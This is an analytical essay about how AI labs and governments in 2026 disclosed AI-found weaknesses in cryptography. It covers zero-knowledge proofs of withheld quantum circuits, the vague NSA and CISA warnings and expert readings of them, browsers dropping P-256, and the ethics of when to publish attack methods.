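The headline figures describe the whole attack, but the proof covers only the circuit for one step, which a quantum computer would repeat 28 times. In the faster version, each step takes at most 2.1 million Toffoli gates, so the repetitions take about 59 million, and known overheads still leave the total below 70 million. Specialists can check that calculation themselves. The estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and nine minutes also depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built at that scale, and the proof does not cover those assumptions.

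### What a checker still has to trust

In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits forged a proof of a circuit that seemed better than either of Google's, and Google's verifier accepted it. Google's program did not check that its secret input was properly formed, so a malformed circuit could perform resource-intensive operations without the program counting them. The program also allowed operations that no quantum computer could carry out. Ryan's circuit used about 6 million Toffoli gates, but the proof gave the count as zero. An expert would have been suspicious of a zero, but a forger could have used the same flaw to report a more believable number.

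Google fixed the program, and the scientific claims were unaffected. Babbush and colleagues revised their paper on 15 April, noting that the new version patched a bug that undermined the proof. For the 16 days before that, anyone who ran the verifier and got a "yes" had no real assurance that the circuit existed. Ryan could find the flaws only because Google had published the program with good documentation, so a lab that uses this method should publish everything except the secret.

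Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof software. The SP1 proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it. That did not matter in March, but it would matter if an AI lab claimed to have broken elliptic curves on ordinary computers, because the lab might be able to forge the proof too. The lab would need a proof system that does not rely on elliptic curves.

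A valid proof can also mislead if the statement it proves is badly worded, as with some of the machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release. Even a correct statement can be hard to interpret. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, a reader objected that Google's hash might belong to a different circuit, and Gidney explained that the proof ties the hash to the circuit that passed the tests.

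Google could use tests because its circuit takes little compute to simulate one step at a time. A lab with a theoretical attack that takes 2^100 operations can't run it. The lab could instead prove that it has a Lean proof of a theorem about how much computation the attack needs, without revealing the proof. In 2024, researchers at Stanford, including Dan Boneh, a co-author of the Google paper, built a prototype that does this, but it could handle only fairly small Lean proofs.

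### Simpler ways to support a claim

The simplest option is to make the claim and ask people to believe it. In *Every call*, an imaginary phone conversation posted on 27 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had "specific information" that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result that put no deployed system in imminent danger. He was proved right three days later, when Anthropic published its lattice papers. Until then, his readers could not check the claim and could only judge it by his record and motives.

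A researcher can prove priority with a hash commitment by publishing the hash of a document and revealing the document later. Anyone can then confirm that the document existed when the hash appeared. The hash doesn't show that the document is correct, since a researcher can also hash a mistaken proof.

Long before computers, scientists used anagrams to record a result without revealing it. Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled Latin phrase in 1676 and revealed it two years later. A good commitment hides the message and prevents the sender from changing it later, and anagrams did not reliably do either. Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a message about moons of Mars. A modern hash commits the sender to one message, because nobody knows how to find a second document with the same hash. But it doesn't hide a short, guessable message, as Charles Hoskinson's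 hash of the lattice paper's title showed.

If an AI lab published a hash commitment to each serious finding on the day it confirmed it, with a salt to prevent guessing, outsiders could later see how long the lab had waited before telling anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported their findings "promptly", and dated hashes would eventually let people check such claims. A lab could still leave out an embarrassing finding, so this would work best if an auditor also saw the lab's full list of findings.

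A lab's most convincing option is to break a challenge key, a public key whose private half it has never had. *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026) suggests factoring a public RSA challenge number or producing a valid signature for such a key. Anyone can check the answer quickly without trusting complicated software. (A CRQC, or "cryptographically relevant quantum computer", is one large enough to break deployed cryptography. Ivezic runs a consultancy that helps organisations prepare for quantum computers, and publishes on PostQuantum.com.) The key has to be too large for known methods to break; RSA-896 was within their reach, so factoring it did not suggest a new method.

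Only a lab with a practical attack can pass this test. Google couldn't have passed it without a quantum computer, nor could Anthropic with its lattice result. A public demonstration would also reveal to every attacker that the scheme can be broken now, but a private one would avoid this. A government agency could generate ten new key pairs, send the lab the public keys and time how long it took to return the private ones. The agency would learn that the attack was real and roughly how fast it was, but not how it worked. This would suit a lab that wanted the NSA's help but worried about giving an intelligence service a new method of attack. Nobody has said publicly whether the companies tried anything like it before the December advisory.

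### Whether withholding the circuit helped

Babbush and colleagues argue that defenders need accurate estimates of how large a machine an attack requires. People who greatly overestimate the size may put off replacing their cryptography. But unsupported estimates can do harm, particularly to cryptocurrencies, whose value depends partly on public confidence. Babbush and colleagues meant the proof to make their warning credible without giving attackers instructions. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first use of zero-knowledge proofs to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly. Succinct expects more organisations to follow, though it makes SP1 and so has an interest in that happening.

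Critics say that withholding the method keeps other scientists from using it. Researchers can't improve a circuit they haven't seen, or tell how much better it could get, so the estimate may stay too high for longer than if Google had published it. Trail of Bits adds that defenders sometimes need the technical details too, and that proving a flaw exists is no substitute for eventually disclosing it.

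Knowing that a result exists also helps others find it. On 1 June, about two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits that need similar resources. Ivezic's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) compares them with Google's.

| Circuit for one step of the attack | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Design public? |
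|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | No |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Yes |

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and explained that Google's team had not expected the secret to last the year. The team had already described a key technique in a paper on a different problem, and Schrottenloher made the connection. Gidney gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail even without that clue, and concluded, "We should just publish openly." Announcing a secret solution attracts far more people to the problem. Those people no longer fear wasting time on something impossible, because they know a solution exists. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details.

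I think Gidney is right about this case. Nobody could have used the circuit in 2026, and an organisation able to build a quantum computer with half a million qubits could probably design the circuit itself, so secrecy protected very little. An attack that runs on ordinary computers is different because anyone who learned the method could use it at once. Even two months of secrecy might give browser makers time to replace a key exchange. But a proof that such an attack exists would start a race to find it, with AI models helping the competitors. A lab whose main aim is secrecy should therefore be wary of publishing a zero-knowledge proof, even one that hides the method completely.

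### The fission comparison

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* (December 2025), Aaronson predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break deployed cryptography. He compared this to physicists' decision to stop publishing on nuclear fission.

In February 1939 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained in the journal *Nature* how a uranium nucleus could split. Leo Szilard was already urging colleagues to keep related results secret, but a French team published measurements that spring suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need and sent their memorandum to the British government instead of a journal. Later that year, American journals began holding back papers on fission.

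The secrecy had mixed results. Frisch and Peierls estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams, when the true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, and few people were in a position to correct them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. Outsiders can usually learn very little from one lab's silence, but Flyorov had seen an entire field suddenly stop publishing.

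The comparison between fission and cryptography is weak in two respects. A country that knew the critical mass still needed enormous factories to separate the uranium, whereas a mathematical attack that runs on an ordinary computer may need only the method. Google's circuit is closer to the fission case because it is useless without a very expensive machine. The second difference favours publication, because organisations that learn of a weakness in elliptic curves can replace them, while Londoners who read the Frisch–Peierls memorandum could not have made their city resistant to atomic bombs.

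Aaronson thought of fission again when he got early notice of Google's plan, but the cryptographers and security experts he most respects pushed back strongly. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and "the answer is that you publish". If publication frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, that might be what was needed. Their experience is good evidence about schemes that people had time to replace, but the field has much less experience of a sudden practical break.

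### If the papers stop

Ivezic expects institutions' lawyers and security officials to prefer complete silence after Google's experience, which is a different lesson from the one Gidney drew. Google's secret came out partly because the company had announced it, given exact figures and named the researchers. A lab that publishes nothing gives competitors none of those clues. If labs stay silent, public papers will no longer show how close anyone is to breaking deployed cryptography. Ivezic had heard rumours that at least two companies were already withholding quantum results, but could not verify the rumours and did not base the argument on them.

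Some of the remaining progress would be invisible to outsiders anyway, because they can track orders for lasers and refrigeration equipment but not improvements in error-correction software. Oratomic, a hardware company that published its own quantum estimates in full on the same day as Google, warned that progress "may not be externally visible".

The December warnings, which Mowshowitz traces to unpublished findings, fit this argument. Even so, public papers will probably still be of some use. Ivezic counted three major papers on quantum attacks against elliptic curves in three months from researchers in France and China, and Google could not have stopped them by staying silent. Published attacks still show the minimum that attackers can do, though it is a mistake to treat them as the maximum.

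Ivezic suggests testing migration plans against the possibility that real capability is one or two years ahead of the published literature. In Mosca's inequality, this means subtracting one or two years from z. If z is two years shorter, the hospital whose records were exposed for 7 years would have to plan for 9.

Silence would also help frauds. For years, companies have claimed to have broken strong RSA keys, and until now the lack of a paper was a good reason to dismiss them. If everyone believes that the best results are secret, frauds can say that the government won't let them publish. Ivezic's answer is to keep demanding a demonstration on a challenge key. That would expose most false claims of a practical break, but someone with a real theoretical break would also fail the test, and would have to offer a zero-knowledge proof or let independent cryptographers see the work.

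## Warning the public without naming the weakness

On 2 December 2026 the US government told the public that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use, but did not say which schemes were weak. Such a warning might get people to replace old schemes without telling attackers where to look, but useful advice tends to reveal what is weak. Within hours, a cryptographer had published a detailed guess at what was weak, based on comparing what the government told operators to look for with what it let them keep.

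### The texts of 2 and 3 December

The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* is the text for the general public. (ONCD, the Office of the National Cyber Director, is the White House's cyber office.) Much of the statement praises American leadership in AI, which the administration calls "Super Intelligence", or SI. In the two sentences that contain the news, the agencies report that American companies "have disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" and that, in their current assessment, recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The agencies want industry and government to upgrade the country's digital infrastructure quickly, but they set no new deadline and give administrators nothing specific to do.

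The NSA addressed its own press release to a narrower group, the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which are mainly classified and military networks. It sounded more worried, describing the discoveries and quantum computing together as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It told organisations to:

- list everything that depends on public-key algorithms, digital signatures and firmware checks;
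- give priority to quantum-resistant firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to change after purchase;
- write the NSA's post-quantum rules into contracts and prefer validated products;
- plan the transition for equipment already in the field, replacing hardware where necessary;
- make sure systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms;
- track and report systems that a quantum computer could break.

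Nothing on this list is specific to a discovery by AI. The NSA could have published the list a year earlier as ordinary preparation for quantum computers.

An accompanying advisory, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, gives technical settings. *NSA encryption warning flags elliptic curves as bitcoin hits a two-year low* (Constantin, 2026) reports that operators should move their servers to TLS 1.3, turn off weaker elliptic curves and enable post-quantum options where the software has them. The NSA accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for roots of trust, and tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems. The advisory also tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to check especially for any not approved under the NSA's current or previous rules. Matishak and Martin describe this as an instruction to find and remove the unapproved methods, but the passage calls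 only for an inventory.

That night, eight technology companies issued a two-sentence statement, which TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* quotes in full. They supported the government's guidance, urged organisations of every kind to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible", and said they were helping with the change. Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* that the statement followed private briefings, so at least some of the signatories probably knew much more than they wrote.

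NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published a short statement late on 3 December. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST did not link to it from its home page or news pages. NIST remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's published research, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old schemes. But it named no algorithm and, as far as Soghoian could tell, did not address the private disclosures.

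| Text | Audience | Main request | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement by the three US bodies | The public, industry and government | Upgrade digital infrastructure | Affected schemes, companies, practical steps |
| NSA press release and advisory | National security systems and their suppliers | Make an inventory, plan replacements, use the listed settings | Which schemes the discoveries affect, and how badly |
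| Statement by eight companies | All organisations | Adopt NIST's post-quantum standards | Affected schemes, interim settings, deadline |
| NIST statement | All organisations, high-risk systems first | Speed up the migration | Affected schemes, the private disclosures, the date of the new timetable |

The assurance about an "immediate and widespread" threat is also less precise than it sounds, because it rules out only a threat that is both. The threat could still be immediate but not widespread, if only a few governments can afford the attack today, or widespread but not immediate, if the attack will become cheap in two years, or neither. A foreign ministry should act at once in the first case, while a supermarket could take a year or more in any of them. Valsorda thought the first case possible, with an attack that is barely practical and too expensive for most organisations to run.

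### How Valsorda read the advisory

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography libraries, wrote for other engineers who might not know the NSA's standing rules. He worked only from the public texts, and his main evidence was the difference between three groups of schemes in the advisory.

| Treatment in the advisory | Schemes |
|---|---|
| Check for these in the inventory | Elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which includes P-256; EdDSA signatures, which include Ed25519; pairing-based cryptography; DSA and old Diffie-Hellman groups |
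| Usable for now as roots of trust | 3,072-bit RSA and P-384, with 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems |
| Move to these | Post-quantum schemes, which for the NSA means ML-KEM and ML-DSA |

DSA and the old Diffie-Hellman groups are obsolete and have almost disappeared from the web. Pairing-based cryptography, a specialised use of elliptic curves, mostly relies on groups of about 256 bits. Valsorda noticed that the remaining items therefore had elliptic curves of about 256 bits in common, and that RSA was missing. He concluded that such curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought RSA and P-384 "might" be fine as a stopgap.

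He also concluded that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. He saw no sign of new doubts about ML-KEM or ML-DSA, since the NSA's main message was simply to adopt post-quantum cryptography, and it mentioned its stricter rules for national security systems only in a footnote.

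Bruce Schneier reached a similar view, though the advice surprised him at first. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reasoned that the post-quantum schemes are newer and less studied than the old ones, and so might be easier for AI to break. The inventory list seemed to explain the advice by implying a break of elliptic-curve systems, though "almost certainly not" one that exposes systems in operation. He quoted Valsorda's analysis, so the two readings are not independent. A source later told him that P-256 had been broken, but this would be separate evidence only if the source knew about the finding and was not just repeating what Valsorda had posted.

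Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew a less confident conclusion from the same list. The NSA's guidance from May 2025 already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so Hurst would have expected those choices with or without a new attack. According to int08h, Nadim Kobeissi made much the same objection, noting that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its approved suite a decade earlier. This is a strong objection to relying on the list, because any agency that checks equipment against its own rules will flag whatever those rules exclude.

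The places where the advisory departs from older guidance are better evidence. The NSA had previously opposed hybrids, but it now allowed them, and Valsorda took this to include the most widely available one, which combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM. That suggests the agency was in a hurry, but it doesn't single out any scheme. (The hybrid even contains one of the curves that Valsorda suspects, which does no harm as long as ML-KEM holds.)

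The tolerance of 2,048-bit RSA is more revealing. The usual estimates are about 112 bits of security for a key of that size and about 128 for P-256, so an agency that still trusted those estimates would normally prefer P-256. A more mundane explanation is that some old equipment supports only RSA.

Valsorda's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the advisory's wording is not enough to prove it. Constantin notes that the NSA has not confirmed the conclusion, and the advisory contains no claim that anyone has broken an algorithm.

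In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin agreed about the curves. He added that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggested that AI had made no progress on factoring, or perhaps had even proved that factoring is hard. Such a proof is unlikely, and the NSA might also have kept RSA as an interim choice after a modest advance in factoring that left 3,072-bit keys with plenty of security.

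Other readers drew much stronger conclusions from less evidence. On the day of the warning, *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the press release "a pretty strong bit of evidence" that AI had found a polynomial-time method for factoring, elliptic curves or both. One commenter raised the "wild possibility" that ordinary computers can efficiently do everything quantum computers can, and another wondered whether a security agency was about to have a working quantum computer. The press release did not rule out any of these ideas, but the advisory's interim settings count against all three. The agency recommended RSA for new roots of trust, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought RSA was about to fail.

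### Chrome and Firefox move away from P-256

On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256. Google presented its change as a way to keep secure web connections safe. According to int08h, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, and Google is also encouraging websites to replace their own P-256 keys.

Certificate authorities are a sensible place to start, because someone who worked out an authority's private key could issue certificates for any site whose name the authority can vouch for, whereas a website's private key would only let them impersonate that site. Chrome's deadline is useful because it removes the old keys. Hurst notes that adding a new root doesn't protect people whose browsers still trust an old one that can be forged.

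The deadline is 102 days after the announcement. That is unusually fast for a change of this kind, but it would be very slow if Google thought criminals could already forge certificates. The timing is consistent with Google expecting the threat to grow, though it may only reflect how quickly certificate authorities can issue replacements.

The browser makers also told the public more than the government had. They named a curve and a date, which gave website owners something to act on without either company having to confirm that anyone had weakened P-256. Their decision also made the suspected target harder to keep secret, because anyone who had doubted Valsorda's reading could now see both companies behaving as though he were right.

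### Prince, Musk and the market

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gave the most alarming warning of anyone who had been briefed. "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it", he wrote on X on the night of 2 December, adding that he could not yet share all the details. He suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the post-quantum standards. When people asked which systems to worry about, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", according to Tsai.

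Prince's answer appeared to conflict with the NSA's advice. An administrator who followed the advisory might replace a P-256 certificate with a 3,072-bit RSA one, then read that Prince, who had been told the secret, thought RSA was affected too. He may only have meant that organisations should eventually replace both, which is true because of quantum computers. His answer also concealed the target better than the NSA's list did, since it covered nearly all the public-key cryptography in common use before the migration.

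According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk posted a warning at 12:18 a.m. on 3 December and wrote 29 hours later that there was "no immediate risk". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories. In Soghoian's account, Joyce called the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Schneier also thought the panicked statements were unwarranted, but he said the NSA "does not make these sorts of statements lightly". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare".

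Some press coverage was calmer in its conclusions than in its opening lines. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Geller began by writing that the government had claimed AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption that "underpins all of modern life". The agencies had made a weaker claim, that the models could solve famous mathematical problems, with "real implications" for cryptography.

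Bitcoin was at a two-year low by 3 December, according to Constantin's headline. Investors had reason to worry, because Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve covered by the NSA's inventory list. No company can replace that curve alone, because the people who run the network have to agree on a change. But the warning can explain only part of the low price. Bitcoin had set its record, above $120,000, in October 2025 and lost about a third of its value within two months, roughly a year before the NSA's warning. Google's March announcement about quantum attacks on the same curve had also already given investors reason for concern.

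A few hours after the government's warning, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, inactive since the network's first year, to newer address formats. Many coins from that period are locked to public keys that anyone can read, so an attacker could start trying to break those keys at any time. Several newer formats reveal only a hash of the key until the owner spends the coins. Whoever moved the coins may well have been reacting to the warning, although the timing is the only public evidence of this.

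The most extreme rumour came on 4 December, when Martin Shkreli falsely claimed that someone had proved P = BQP. A reader on LessWrong had suggested the same thing two days earlier as a guess about what the NSA knew. Most specialists found Shkreli's claim ridiculous, but nothing in the official texts would have helped anyone else dismiss it, so OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it.

### Whether the vagueness helped

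Defenders of the warning made two main arguments. The first, from Prince, was that the researchers had given industry a chance to act before their techniques became public. The second was that people already know what to do. Hurst argues that they can adopt post-quantum key exchange without settling the question about the curves, and that even a vague public advisory helps. Hardware buyers can cite it when the procurement department asks why a device must support new algorithms, and every vendor gets the same message at the same time.

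It is hard to tell how many people acted because of the public texts. Google and Cloudflare acted quickly, but Cloudflare had received a briefing and Google had been talking to the government since the summer, so their reaction shows little about how well the warning worked on outsiders. Valsorda is a better example because he had only the public texts. Within hours he was discussing how to drop 256-bit key exchange wherever he had the authority. But he is one of the few people who could work out what the texts might mean, and even he found them "somewhat hard to interpret".

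An earlier security upgrade suggests that official urging does not achieve much by itself. The US government told its agencies to adopt DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address system, by December 2009. Hurst notes that nearly seventeen years later, government scans still find federal domains without the signatures.

Criticism came quickly. According to Mowshowitz, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the communications on the evening of 2 December. Mowshowitz takes the threat seriously but agreed that the communications were "not ideal". Soghoian, who has made one of the fullest versions of the complaint, fears something like the upgrade before the year 2000, when companies had to correct the dates in old software, but without the years of planning and testing. A rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important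 systems down. He also points out that the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Administrators who remember Dual_EC_DRBG may hesitate to take unexplained advice from that agency.

A warning that doesn't name the weak scheme does damage even if nobody panics, because defenders don't know which systems to replace first. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 systems, of which 300 rely on a weakened elliptic curve and 700 on RSA, and its staff can replace 300 systems a year. If they know which scheme is weak, they can replace all 300 vulnerable systems in the first year. If they know only that "some cryptography" is weak and work in an arbitrary order, they will replace about 90 of the vulnerable systems that year, leaving about 210 exposed.

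The public also saw very different dates. Chrome's deadline was March 2027, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre kept its target of the start of 2031 for the most important systems. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a statement quoted by Otto that most users should take "a measured approach". Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, whereas hardly anyone needs to protect an Amazon purchase history for that long. A warning that is urgent for a spy agency can therefore be routine for a shop, but the public texts did little to explain the difference.

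The secrecy was also only partial. If Valsorda is right, the advisory hid the target from expert readers for a few hours. Any foreign intelligence service has experts who could make the same comparison. Ordinary administrators most needed the information but were much less likely to work it out. If he is wrong, organisations may rush to replace P-256 while the weakness is somewhere else.

A government that wants to hide which scheme is weak has to treat all the old ones alike, as Prince did. It would tell everyone to replace RSA and elliptic curves together, without recommending either as a safer alternative to the other. That is reasonable if post-quantum replacements are available for nearly every system. It works badly for certificates, because many devices can't yet use ML-DSA and their owners need to know which older scheme is safest in the meantime. A government that recommends one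 old scheme over another gives away much of the secret and might as well name the weak one. The NSA could reply that its settings matched its earlier guidance and so revealed less than people think, but that defence weakened when Google and Mozilla named P-256.

### What a usable warning contains

An administrator needs four things from a warning, and none of them requires the issuer to describe an attack.

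| Element | What the public got by 3 December | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Affected schemes | "Some cryptography currently in use" | Names and key sizes, and a list of schemes that are not affected |
| Urgency | No "immediate and widespread" threat | Who is at risk first, with separate dates for key exchange and signatures |
| Interim settings | Hybrids, P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA, in an advisory for national security systems | The same settings in a notice addressed to everyone |
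| Next update | A new timetable from NIST "soon" | A fixed date |

The list of unaffected schemes matters almost as much as the list of affected ones. If the agencies had said publicly that the findings did not concern 3,072-bit RSA, many administrators could have left those keys alone for now, and the rumours about factoring would have been much less credible. If the findings did concern RSA, people following the advisory needed to know that before they issued new RSA certificates.

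The issuer can describe urgency without giving the attack's precise cost, since that figure might help other researchers guess the method. It could say that only a well-funded government could mount the attack this year, and that it expects the cost to fall. Key exchange and signatures need separate dates, because only a broken key exchange exposes traffic recorded earlier. The best public clue about urgency came on 5 December, when OpenAI and Anthropic said they would switch their own systems by the first half of 2027.

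Interim settings should be specific enough to copy. Valsorda's advice to engineers was a good model. He told them to use a named hybrid for web connections and to move private certificates to ML-DSA, with 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as the fallback. He also ranked the options, so anyone who couldn't use the best one knew what to try next.

In a hypothetical example, an agency could give a complete warning by saying that scheme A is weaker than its designers intended and that schemes B and C are unaffected. It would add that governments may be able to forge signatures under scheme A within a year, and that everyone should use scheme B until their equipment supports scheme C. It would also promise another report on 15 January. This warning would fit in a short press release and reveal nothing about the method to an attacker, though it would confirm the target.

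The date of the next update is the easiest element to provide, and it reveals nothing about the weakness. The agency should issue the update on that date even if it has nothing new to report, because an administrator who expects more information on 15 January can put off an expensive decision until then. Without a date, people have to decide whether each new rumour is the update they have been waiting for.

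## Choosing when to publish the method

Once a warning is out, the lab still has to decide whether and when to publish the method. That depends mostly on how long others would need to find it. A lab that can keep a secret can wait for the rest of the world to migrate if rediscovery would take decades. But if others could find the method within months, the lab may soon be hiding it only from defenders.

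### What publication gives attackers and defenders

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. Full instructions for a weapon are a data hazard. A general approach can be an idea hazard, because a capable reader can work out the details. Merely pointing people towards a promising target is an attention hazard. The warning of 2 December contained no mathematics, but it created an attention hazard because every code-breaking agency could learn from it that AI can now find weaknesses in cryptography in use. Keeping the method secret therefore gives less protection than it did before the warning.

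Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a fix exists, and how hard the fix is to distribute. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more, because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically.

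In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A broken elliptic curve would pose a similar problem for cars and payment terminals with the algorithm built into their hardware, while browsers that update themselves could be patched. Publishing the break could therefore help defend the web but endanger those devices.

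Publication helps attackers most if they can use a method but couldn't have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A large intelligence service may be above it and a petty criminal below it. AI probably lowers both ends of the zone, because a criminal with a good coding model can turn a mathematics paper into a working attack, and a smaller state with a strong model may be able to find the attack without the paper.

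Defenders can't repair a broken scheme, but they need the method that broke it to check what else is vulnerable. Without the method, outside mathematicians can't test the companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards or find out whether it extends to larger curves or less common schemes. In the passage Willison reproduced, Matthew Green hopes that AI will make the cryptanalysis literature "a lot more robust", which also depends on labs adding their results to it.

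The same outside attention can reduce the computing power an attack needs. CIRG expects improvements to Anthropic's lattice attack soon after its publication, which is tolerable because the attack is so far from practical. If a withheld attack needs only slightly more computing power than attackers have, publishing it could lead to improvements that make it practical. The labs reportedly told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, so the amount required may be most of what protects people at present.

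Silence benefits whoever holds the method. The holder can improve the attack without competition and knows which of its own systems to replace first. If the attack works on a key exchange, the amount of recorded traffic the holder could read also grows every day. Bostrom cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that insiders gain status and power from access to secrets, and concludes that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. This applies to intelligence agencies more than to labs, which have little use for other people's traffic.

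Partial information is also harmful, and Bostrom notes that the best response is sometimes to provide more. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that rumours lasted two weeks before the lattice papers appeared. By 5 December, a US official was telling Caputo and colleagues that "people don't need to hoard food". Most of this confusion could have been avoided without publishing any method, so it supports naming the affected schemes more than releasing an attack.

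### When several labs hold the same result

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that a lab's paper might do little extra harm because another lab will publish soon, since every lab could make the same argument. They suggest that a lab ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. A lab can still legitimately consider whether attackers will find the method on their own.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a related problem. When several well-meaning groups can each take a step that affects everyone, and each follows its own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because the most optimistic group can act alone.

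Suppose five labs know the same attack and publishing it now would be a mistake. If each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage groups from acting alone. But if publishing is right and requires unanimous consent, the same error rate gives about a 41% chance that at least one lab blocks it. A majority vote would get either case wrong less than 1% of the time, provided the labs' mistakes are independent.

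OpenAI and Anthropic may not have decided independently to withhold the methods. They consulted the same government and face similar commercial pressures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate judgements would be. A vote that included browser makers and academic cryptographers would be more informative, but it would also mean telling more people about the methods.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, objects that acting without permission has often been beneficial, and notes that the original paper concedes history does not clearly support its principle. One example from cryptography is John Gilmore's posting of the paper that Xerox had withheld. But that paper described new ciphers. A practical attack can't be taken back if publishing it proves to be a mistake, while a lab that waited too long can still publish later.

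*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers groups that learn from each other's restraint. If a lab knows that four others have the same attack and have all chosen silence, it should doubt its own wish to publish. If it doesn't know whether they have the attack, their silence could mean they haven't found it, which is a good reason for labs to compare findings privately, perhaps through a trusted third party.

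### Near-simultaneous proofs in July and November

A case from 2026 suggests that rediscovery can be very fast. On 23 July, Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted a proof about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two usable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result three hours and 18 minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that neither team knew of the other.

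Both teams credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Ragavan directed the model in two-hour stretches, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a UCLA system that helps models propose and criticise solutions. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier. With the model, going from the idea to a paper took about two weeks.

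The teams' searches were not fully independent. Both teams used the same model, and Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk in Berkeley that month. Much of the answer was also already in print. The scheme the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and colleagues had published earlier in the year, so the new contribution was the proof that it was more secure than anyone had shown.

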